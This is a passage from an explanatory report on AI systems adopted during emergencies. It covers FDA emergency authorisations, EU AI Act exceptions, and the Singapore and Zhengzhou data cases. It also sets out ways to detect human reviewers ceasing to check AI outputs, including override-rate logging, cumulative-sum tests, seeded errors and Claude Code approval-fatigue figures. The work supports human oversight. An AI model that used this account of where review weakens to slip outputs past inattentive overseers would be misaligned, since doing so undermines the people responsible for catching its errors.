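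An FDA enforcement policy of 20 March 2020 let makers of devices that measure vital signs adapt them for remote monitoring or home use without a new application, as McDermott's *FDA Update* explains. Under the policy for scanners and imaging software, companies could modify image-analysis software to help monitor COVID-19 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19*. But the FDA considered it risky to market the software as able to triage or diagnose the disease on its own, or to predict a patient's outcome. The agency was therefore more willing to relax the rules for software that informs doctors than for software that comes close to making decisions itself.

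By April 2023 the FDA had issued more than 950 emergency authorisations for devices, according to Goodwin's *The Long Unwinding Road* (2023). Few of them seem to have been for prediction software, since the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists only two products under "predictive screening".

One of them was CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical. It applies machine learning to intensive-care records and warns staff when a patient will probably need, within eight hours, a breathing tube or drugs to support blood pressure. FDA records show that the company applied for ordinary clearance on 18 March 2020 and got it on 9 January 2021, more than seven months after the emergency authorisation on 26 May 2020.

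FDA (2020) authorised CLEWICU because it "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweighed the risks, and no adequate approved alternative existed. The evidence was a test on past patients' records and a study of how people used the software. The agency waived its manufacturing-quality rules and barred the company from advertising the product as safe or effective. The authorisation was justified by COVID-19 but covered all adults in intensive care, because the agency decided that hospitals couldn't feasibly restrict the software to COVID-19 patients.

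None of the patients in the training or test data had COVID-19, according to FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020). Only 4.7% of the respiratory-failure alerts were correct, and the software missed 46% of the patients who later needed a breathing tube. MedTech Dive had reported that 5.5% of the alerts were correct when the software was authorised. A week after that, the company asked to correct its validation results, and FDA (2020) approved the new tables on 30 June.

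The software gave about 20 false alarms for every correct alert, so staff, like Copenhagen's dispatchers, were unlikely to obey every one. It would have been more dangerous to assume that nothing was wrong when the software gave no alert.

The second product, COViage, had more relevant evidence. Dascena had tested it on 197 COVID-19 patients in five hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients*. In September, FDA (2020) authorised it only for patients with confirmed COVID-19.

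### What happened to the permissions

CLEWICU's ordinary clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, left out the respiratory-failure model and added one that labels patients as low-risk. Hospitals then asked to use the software outside intensive care, and FDA (2024) extended the clearance to other critical-care areas, such as emergency resuscitation rooms and step-down units.

| | Emergency authorisation, 2020 | Ordinary clearance, 2021 | Wider clearance, 2024 |
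|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts respiratory failure | Yes | No | No |
| Labels patients as low-risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where hospitals may use it | Intensive care | Intensive care | All critical-care areas |
| Blood-pressure alerts that were correct | 18.5% | 22.3% | 12% and 10% (two datasets) |
| Blood-pressure events it caught | 56.9% | 60.6% | 63% and 69% |

The fall in correct alerts doesn't prove that the model got worse, because the share also drops when the predicted event is rarer.

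The low-risk label probably matters more than the alerts, because a full hospital has a strong motive to accept outputs that free beds. In the 2021 test, the software gave the label to about 4% of cases that were not low-risk. The approved wording warns doctors not to base "therapeutic decisions" solely on the predictions, but it is unclear whether moving a patient out of intensive care counts as one.

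The respiratory model is still available only under the emergency authorisation, although the US public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. The authorisation depends on a separate declaration that had no fixed end date. In June 2026 the health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified the declaration, and FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* gives 26 December 2026 as its end date. The government's stated reason was that approved COVID-19 treatments are now widely available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). After that date, the FDA doesn't intend to object if a company keeps distributing a product while its ordinary application is under review.

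Under FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023), the enforcement policy for imaging and several others ended in November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency expired. The remote-monitoring policy had the same deadline. Nearly three weeks before that date, FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring* (2023) replaced it with a version that has no expiry date, on the grounds that experience supported keeping the policy. The new version drops oximeters and thermometers, and it doesn't cover changes that generate new alarms.

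### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking emergency calls and many police tools. Before selling such a system, a company has to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements.

Article 46, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, lets a national authority allow a specific system into use before the assessment is finished. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission is temporary and applies only in that country. In urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies may start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the outputs. The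 European Commission's *Recital 130* justifies this flexibility on the grounds that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health and safety.

On paper this is stricter than the American approach. The FDA accepted a lower standard of evidence, whereas Article 46 postpones the assessment but keeps the standard. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. But it may have trouble judging this with little time and no finished assessment. Article 46 also doesn't cover AI in medical devices, so a European counterpart of CLEWICU would need to use the separate exception in EU device law.

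Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A riot alone doesn't qualify. The country must have a law permitting such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop and delete the data and results. Even with approval, they may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

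Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. That exception doesn't depend on an emergency, so a government could make it permanent. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for checking an output, so a police force could comply with it even if two exhausted officers approved every match.

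Most of these rules don't bind anyone yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products start in 2028. Article 14 is therefore not yet in effect, and there is little to waive under Article 46 until the requirements apply, whatever its formal start date.

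The rules on live face recognition have applied since February 2025. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes the amendment's additions to Article 5, which concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. So as of December 2026, EU law requires police to get approval for live face recognition but doesn't yet require two people to check a match.

### Singapore's contact data and Zhengzhou's red codes

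Singapore's TraceTogether is the best-known case of data collected in an emergency becoming available for a second use. From March 2020 the app, and later a token, used Bluetooth to log which users had been nearby. The government said it would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, the minister Desmond Tan told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the programme, admitted the next day that he hadn't thought of that law when he gave that assurance.

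Police had used the data once, in a murder investigation. In February 2021 parliament limited their access to seven categories of serious crime. Two years later the government shut the programme down and said it had deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

TraceTogether shows a weakness of emergency safeguards. Its database was created for the emergency, but the police's power to obtain the data came from an ordinary law older than the pandemic, so an expiry date on the emergency legislation wouldn't have blocked their access. The case offers little evidence about deference to software, because TraceTogether gave police no score or recommendation.

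China's health codes came much closer to making decisions. An app showed each person a green, yellow or red code, and guards turned away anyone with a red one. In June 2022, people who couldn't withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in its capital, Zhengzhou. Many found their codes had turned red for no medical reason. The city's discipline authority later announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom weren't in Zhengzhou. It punished five officials.

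Officials had chosen these people's results themselves; no algorithm had judged them to be infectious. This worked because guards and ticket gates all over the country routinely stopped people or let them through based on the colour. Once everyone defers to a system's output, whoever controls that output can use it for other purposes.

The authorities punished the officials within weeks, after public anger, but the health codes lasted about another six months, until China dropped most checks in December 2022 when it gave up its zero-COVID policy. The city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data from the pandemic. It is harder to find out what other cities did with their data.

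### Do emergency powers ratchet upwards?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a crisis and then shrinks, but not back to where it would otherwise have been. Software adopted in a crisis may also stay in use, because by the end the hospital or police force has already paid for it and trained its staff. Keeping it usually takes no decision, whereas whoever decides to end its use may get the blame if something later goes wrong. The FDA's emergency authorisations, which lasted more than three years beyond the public health emergency, fit this account well.

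Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors, criticised the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argued that its supporters hadn't identified a convincing mechanism, and that civil liberties in the US had often recovered after wars.

The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because people write about emergency measures that persisted and forget those that ended. Suppose governments adopt 100 measures and 10 persist. If writers cover nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that ended, half of the well-known cases will have persisted, although the true rate is 10%.

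Avoiding this bias requires a list of measures made before anyone knew how they would turn out. The FDA's pandemic device policies come fairly close. In March 2023 the agency marked four of them for revision and scheduled a longer list to lapse, and those lapsed as planned. This counts against the idea that rules relaxed in an emergency generally stay relaxed, though most of those policies had nothing to do with AI, and a simple count gives a trivial policy the same weight as an important one.

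Other emergency uses also ended or were due to end. Human moderators returned to YouTube and Facebook, England dropped its grading formula within days, and NYU's researchers planned to retire their discharge model. Police face searches are weak evidence on whether emergency uses last, because forces were already using them before the riots.

It can be reasonable to keep using an AI system after the emergency ends. CLEWICU's blood-pressure model stayed in use because it passed ordinary review, and hospitals wanted more of it. Continued use is worrying when nobody has to justify it again.

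### Expiry dates, logs and later reviews

An expiry date forces somebody to justify extending an emergency measure, but it doesn't guarantee that they will examine the evidence closely. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill.

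A 2023 French law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to scan camera footage for events such as crowd surges until March 2025, and it provided for a formal evaluation. Although the Olympics were a planned event and not a crisis, the law relaxed the rules temporarily, as emergency laws do. An official committee found that the software performed unevenly, but parliament still voted to extend the trial. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because parliament had attached it to an unrelated transport bill. The government then put a new extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

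There is less evidence about logging duties. The FDA told hospitals to keep records of CLEWICU's use, but it didn't ask them to note whether staff followed an alert. The AI Act will go further for remote biometric identification. Article 12 requires the system to log each period of use, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Like Article 14, it doesn't apply until December 2027. This logging requirement may conflict with the duty to delete the results of an unapproved live search. Deletion protects the person the system picked out, but it could destroy the evidence of what the police did.

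The clearest example of a review that worked comes from criminal prosecutions, not software. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service checked every completed prosecution under the new pandemic laws. Its first results, in May 2020, showed that all 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong, as were 12 of 187 under the lockdown regulations. Police had been using powers meant for potentially infectious people on other people. Because the review began during the emergency and covered every completed case, prosecutors could withdraw the wrong charges or send the cases back to court within weeks.

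## How records of use could reveal the change

The Crown Prosecution Service could find its wrong charges because every prosecution leaves a file that a second lawyer can read. When a nurse accepts an AI output with one click, the only trace may be a timestamp. Outsiders can't tell how long Israeli analysts spent on each name Lavender produced, or how many videos YouTube removed in 2020 without anyone looking at them, because no log of either is public. A hospital or police force that recorded how its staff reviewed AI outputs could notice during a crisis that they had stopped checking.

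### Signals worth logging

A deployer (the organisation that uses a system, rather than the developer that built it) can collect most of the useful signals automatically, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More outputs per reviewer | Staff can't examine them all | Cases take less time |
| Less time per output | Staff only glance at it | Staff have had practice |
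| Lower override rate | Staff have stopped disagreeing | The system has improved |
| Staff open the scan, file or recording less often | They rely on the output alone | They saw the evidence at the bedside |
| New user groups or purposes | Nobody trained the users or tested the use | A planned expansion |
| Lowered threshold | Managers want more outputs | A correction after a proper test |

The number of outputs per reviewer gives the earliest warning. If a proper review takes six minutes and a reviewer decides 25 cases in an hour, at least 15 of those cases weren't properly reviewed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present but unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

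Time per output is a rougher guide. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced a defect the visible checks didn't reveal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that gap is presumably the time it took to fix the code. How much participants typed or moved the mouse made no difference to whether they caught the defect, so treating logged clicks as a sign of attention would be misleading. Confidence was no help either, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

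*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The proposal is new, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

New users and changed thresholds can be recorded in a dated entry with a name and a reason, which needs hardly any analysis. Such an entry would have shown who moved the Bureau of Prisons' PATTERN cut-off and when. A list of new accounts would show a hospital that its borrowed junior staff had started using a tool that was new to them. These records are probably the easiest to keep, and they can reveal a change in use before any decision goes wrong.

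### Why override data are often missing

Overrides are hard to count because someone has to link each human action to an earlier output. Suppose a screen shows a low-risk score for a patient at 14:00, and a doctor moves the patient to intensive care at 17:30. The hospital's computers store both events without linking them. The doctor may have rejected the score, never seen it, or agreed with a later one (a score like Epic's would have updated 14 times in between). Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that working systems often don't record this link, and that each organisation would have to define it for itself.

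Responses to pop-up alerts are easier to track because the doctor has to do something to dismiss them, which is probably why so many published override rates concern medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. A hospital that knows only how often its doctors dismiss alerts therefore has little idea whether they are right to do so.

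Young proposes recording whether each piece of an AI agent's work finished without review, was accepted by a person after review, was overridden by a person, was handed to a person by design, or was abandoned. The most important distinction is between work that someone accepted after review and work that nobody looked at. A team that has stopped reviewing can look excellent on an ordinary usage dashboard, with lots of completed work and no overrides. Young hasn't built this part of the method and found no published data that could calibrate it.

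Linking an output to the decision that follows is much easier when the output appears than afterwards. The software can number each output, record who opened it and attach the number to the next decision that person enters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, goes further and recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. That would supply the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. It also adds work to every case, so an overstretched team would be tempted to drop it first.

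### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's staff handle 200 AI outputs a day and normally override 12% of them. During a flood, the rate falls to 6%. A monthly average would be slow to show this. If the drop began with six days left in a 30-day month, that month's average would still be 10.8%.

A cumulative-sum test reacts faster because it updates after every decision. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the rate has fallen. Each decision contributes

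ln(chance of that decision at a 6% override rate ÷ chance of it at 12%)

An accepted output therefore adds ln(0.94/0.88), or about 0.066, to the total, and an override adds ln(0.06/0.12), or about −0.693. If the total would fall below zero, the test sets it to zero, so that months of normal work can't build up a large negative total that hides a later change.

At the normal rate, the average change per decision is (0.88 × 0.066) − (0.12 × 0.693), or about −0.025, and the total stays near zero. After the rate falls to 6%, the average is (0.94 × 0.066) − (0.06 × 0.693), or about +0.020. The total then drifts upwards and reaches a threshold of 5 after roughly 245 decisions, a little over a day, though the resets make the true average slightly shorter. The time varies a lot by chance, but the alarm always takes at least 76 decisions, because reaching 5 requires at least 76 acceptances.

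The threshold is a compromise between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm figures here are rough calculations for a hospital where nothing has changed.

| Threshold | Decisions until the alarm, after a real fall | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 150 | 900 decisions (4 to 5 days) |
| 5 | about 245 | 7,500 decisions (5 to 6 weeks) |
| 7 | about 340 | 57,000 decisions (9 months) |

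Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 delays the alarm by half a day but removes most of the false alarms. That seems worthwhile, because a team that gets a false alarm every week will soon ignore the real ones. But the calculation assumes that each decision is independent. On a real ward, one nurse who rarely overrides anything may handle 40 cases in a row, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than in the table.

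*KAISEN* (2026) reports the same trade-off in an experiment on clinical risk models, with 48 simulated runs at each setting. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight cut the false alarms from 59 to 11. The test still detected 38 of the 48 changes, compared with 41 before, but the median delay rose from zero monitoring periods to two.

A hospital could buy an AI monitoring product instead. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that designers of traditional charts first fix the average time between false alarms, then compare how quickly the charts detect changes of different sizes. It finds that AI-based charts are rarely designed this way. This favours the simpler test, at least for a hospital that must decide in advance how many false alarms its staff can tolerate.

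Medicine has long used such tests. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite cumulative-sum charts for surgeons' results and a related test that researchers ran on mortality data from the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients. They propose charting how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that grades other AI systems' work. A rise in their chart would be the worrying sign, whereas in the flood example it is a fall.

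A hospital should also watch for a rise in overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. A second running total with the signs reversed would detect such a rise.

### Why the alarm is ambiguous

The override rate could also fall because of better software, easier cases, or a different mix of patients and staff. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Trainees overrode 64% and senior faculty 56%. If a disaster filled that department with severe cases and brought in its senior doctors, the override rate would probably fall without any change in how people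 worked.

More numbers for the flooded hospital show how much the consequences can differ. For simplicity, assume that staff never reject a correct output.

| Per 200 outputs | Before | Better system or easier cases | Staff check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Override rate | 12% | 6% | 6% |

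The alarm would go off at the same time in both cases, although the number of wrong outputs that staff accept has halved in one and tripled in the other.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine is sometimes wrong and the operator never overrides it, the operator isn't really reviewing. In the flooded hospital, a 6% override rate would be alarming next to a 15% error rate but not next to a 7.5% one. But the current error rate is hard to find out when conditions have just changed.

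### Finding out what happened

A seeded error is a wrong output that somebody inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. In the flooded hospital, staff would catch 80% of seeded errors if the system or the cases had changed, and 40% if people were checking less. A gap that large takes few tests to detect. With 20 seeded errors, a team that still catches 80% would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, and a team that had dropped to 40% would catch 13 or more only about 2% of the time.

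The seeded errors need to look like real ones, because even an inattentive reviewer would notice an absurd one. They may also change the behaviour they measure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and come from a programming study, but they suggest that telling reviewers about an error they missed might make them more attentive on the next case and have little effect on the rest of the shift.

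Seeded errors can't show whether the system improved or the cases became easier, but the hospital can check by rerunning the software on a fixed set of old cases with known answers. If the results match last month's, any change in the software didn't affect those cases, and easier new cases become the likelier explanation.

In a blind second reading, another clinician judges a case without seeing the system's output or the first decision. The output is hidden because wrong AI suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. Blind readers should also examine some cases where the first clinician and the system agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Ten blind readings a day of cases where staff accepted the output would find about one wrong acceptance every three days before the flood, and about one a day if staff had stopped checking properly.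 This is slower than seeding errors, but it uses real mistakes.

The second reader isn't always right. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A hospital has to know how often its clinicians disagree with one another before it can interpret their disagreement with a machine.

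Another method is to pick some cases at random and have staff decide them without the system. If decisions made with and without the system used to differ in 5% of cases and now differ in 20%, its influence has grown. This comparison directly measures the system's effect on decisions, as the bail trial in Dane County did, but not whether that effect is good or bad.

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, warns that when staff are compared with and without the system, its benefit can appear to grow even as their performance falls in both conditions. If performance drops from 90 to 85 with the system and from 80 to 70 without it, the apparent benefit rises from 10 points to 15. He adds that taking the system away shows what people can do now but not what they could have done if they had never used it.

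Deference can also hide a decline in the system itself. When staff treat a patient because a score predicts deterioration, the patient may recover, and the correct prediction then looks wrong. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that a monitor that ignores this effect may raise too many alarms or too few. One solution is to look only at untreated patients, but this leaves hardly any high-risk patients in the data if staff treat nearly everyone with a high score.

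Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated this problem. Excessive trust in the model greatly delayed the alarm when the model had got worse mainly for high-risk patients, but made little difference when it had got worse for low-risk patients too. They also tested their method on surgical records, using a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an alarm went off for a version of the calculator that had not changed since before the pandemic, while a version that kept learning from new data stayed accurate.

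### What is acceptable in an emergency

Planting a false sepsis alert during a surge could send a nurse away from a patient who is really ill. A false low-risk label is worse if somebody acts on it. Planted errors should therefore use invented or past patients, and the software should stop any resulting order from taking effect. Even then, reviewing twenty planted cases at six minutes each takes two hours, which a ward with half its staff off sick may not have.

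Hiding a system's output at random is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the output helps. That was roughly the case at NYU Langone in 2020, when the discharge trial hid the system's score for half the patients. Hiding the output would be hard to defend if a good trial had already shown that the tool reduced deaths. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding recommendations as an option only where it is ethical.

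Blind second readings raise the fewest objections because clinicians can do them after the surge. Software can set aside one in twenty cases at random, and clinicians can later judge them using only the information available at the time. The results come too late to help those patients, but they are far better evidence than most hospitals had after 2020. A reasonable plan might be to run the cumulative-sum test continuously, plant a few errors only when it signals a change, and do the second readings after the surge.

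Reviewers should know beforehand that some outputs will be deliberate errors, though not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a change of task or retraining. If a miss led to a disciplinary hearing instead, reviewers would put their effort into spotting the tests.

### General-purpose assistants

An emergency manager may use a chatbot on their phone without their agency knowing. Wrong outputs are also harder to recognize from a chatbot than from a triage score that a hospital buys, because the chatbot has no fixed output to accept or reject. The company that runs the chatbot has records of the conversations but can't let its staff read them freely.

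Some companies deal with this by having software classify the conversations and showing researchers only totals for large groups. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people this way. The sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. This kind of agent works in steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask the user to approve each one.

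Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why approvals alone are a poor measure of control. New users let Claude Code run without asking them to approve individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also have been working on harder problems that needed more correction.

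Users who keep the approval prompts don't necessarily read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do disagree with it when they consider the question worth their time.

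A seeded-error test gave clearer evidence. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one approval prompt per session with an obviously dangerous command, which wouldn't run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result because it supported a decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

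That decision may well make the product safer. But the log now records fewer human approvals and refusals, so a falling override rate can no longer show that people have stopped paying attention.

Few studies record how people hand over work outside programming. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 people at an Italian technical university watch short videos and inspect an AI's answers to questions about them. After each of seven videos, participants said whether they would let the AI summarise a similar video. They chose to delegate fully in 12.2% of the 392 trials, to use the AI but check its work in 58.7%, and to do without it in 29.1%. Even in trials where they gave the AI one of the two highest trust ratings, 79% wanted to keep some control.

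These figures describe intentions, and a participant who promises to check every summary might not do it with 40 videos waiting. Each further task also raised the odds of choosing a more trusting option by about 22%, even after the researchers allowed for stated trust, though they treat this result as exploratory. In a proposal that nobody has tested yet, Chiatti and colleagues suggest that the next studies log how much of the task people hand over, what they check, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. These studies would also record time pressure, which a study of crises would need.

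### What developers and deployers can each see

A developer knows exactly when the model changed and can compare thousands of customers. It can see, for example, that people everywhere began approving more actions on the day of a new release. A single hospital would see only its own change and might attribute it to its nurses.

But the developer usually can't see what happened next. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it can't reliably link separate requests from other companies' products. It also can't tell whether a person reviews the output later. To protect privacy, its analysis leaves out groups that are too small, so the handful of emergency managers writing flood warnings in one county would probably not appear.

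The deployer knows who was on shift, how many patients were waiting and whether the decision turned out well. It can see that a doctor phoned a colleague before accepting a score. But it often lacks details of how people used the tool. Young notes that the reports companies get about office assistants cover how often employees use them, but not whether the task succeeded.

Detecting a crisis effect in the use of a general-purpose assistant would require combining the developer's usage records with the customer's staffing and incident records. The developer could send each large customer daily counts of its approvals, interruptions and model changes, and the customer could compare them with its own records without sending any patient data back. This method would miss staff who secretly use personal accounts, as do many emergency managers whose agencies ban generative AI.

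### Who should get the alarm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that a hospital's senior clinicians and safety teams should interpret the signals, both in weekly or monthly reviews and whenever something changes suddenly. In the flooded hospital, reduced checking lets through 12 more wrong outputs a day, so 360 could accumulate before a monthly meeting discussed the problem. The alarm should therefore go to someone on duty who can change staffing or, like the committee that paused Michigan's sepsis alerts, stop the system.

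The reviewers' direct manager may be the wrong person to receive the records. A manager who is judged on how quickly the queue moves benefits when reviewers stop checking. Managers could also use the records to rate individuals, and reviewers would then leave each case open for an extra minute before accepting it. Mitchell and colleagues warn about both surveillance and this kind of gaming. Young would measure only groups of at least 50 people over 60 days. That protects staff, but it means a night shift of six nurses could not be measured during a two-week surge. Reporting by ward and shift, without names, might be a workable compromise, although on a small ward everyone would know who was meant.

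Before switching the system off, the person who gets the alarm can plant a few errors to test whether checking has got worse. If it has, they can bring in reviewers from elsewhere, raise the threshold so that fewer outputs arrive, or hide each output until the reviewer has entered a judgement. They can also limit the system to cases where a mistake does little harm. Carrying on is sometimes the right decision, because a hurried doctor may do better following a good tool than working alone. In that case someone has at least chosen openly, as YouTube's managers did in March 2020.

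Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off an AI check can also be risky, because it may be blocking unsafe outputs or sending urgent cases to a doctor, so a hospital should first make sure its fallback works. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular drills that measure how long it takes to stop the system. EU law will require a stop button for high-risk systems, but the button is of little use to a hospital that no longer has enough staff to work without the software.

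### When the log fails too

A flood can cut the network and force staff to use paper, which leaves a gap in the system's records. Borrowed nurses may share one login because nobody has had time to create accounts, so the records could attribute six people's work to one unusually fast reviewer. An organisation short of reviewers may also stop measuring some things, as Facebook did in 2020.

Missing records can also skew the override rate. Accepting an output often takes one click, while rejecting it may require a typed reason. If the staff in the flooded hospital still reject 24 outputs a day, but half the time click "accept" to clear the screen and then phone the ward with a different instruction, the log would show a 6% override rate and set off the alarm, even though the staff were checking as carefully as ever. It is more dangerous when the log hides a real drop in checking. If outputs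 that nobody reviews take effect without creating an entry, the worst cases are missing from the log and the rate can stay at a reassuring 12%.

A hospital can guard against this by comparing its log with a count that doesn't depend on the software, such as the number of patients who arrived. If 200 people came in and the log contains decisions about only 120, someone should ask the ward how staff are handling the other 80.

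## How tests before deployment could predict the change

Even with a good log, a hospital can see that staff have stopped checking only after some wrong outputs have got through. To find out earlier, it would have to test its own staff with the system before relying on it, make the work as hard as it would be in a surge, and count how many wrong outputs they accept. Most AI testing measures how often the system is right, which is easier to do.

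### Why accuracy isn't enough

Suppose two triage tools each misjudge 10 patients in 100. The first makes absurd mistakes, and a nurse catches nine of the ten. The second makes mistakes on subtle cases that she also finds hard, and she catches two. The tools are equally accurate, but she misses one mistake with the first and eight with the second. If she is overloaded and catches only five of the first tool's mistakes, five get through instead of one, although the tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

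*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) criticizes many benchmarks for treating an AI system as a replacement for human judgement and not modelling how human and AI errors interact. How well people and AI perform together is hard to predict from how each performs alone. Heydari cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

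Testing people and AI together can still mislead if only an average is reported. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. One version of the display showed only the AI's overall verdict, while another added explanations and a separate verdict for each type of input.

| | Overall verdict only | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
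| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Responded correctly overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the fuller display, acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56% to 65%, even though the display looks better in the last row. People followed the AI more often but got no better at telling when it was wrong. The fuller display is worse if accepting wrong advice does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

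### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University ran one of the largest joint tests in healthcare. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each judged 10 intensive-care cases from charts of vital signs and test results. Depending on the test condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

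*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

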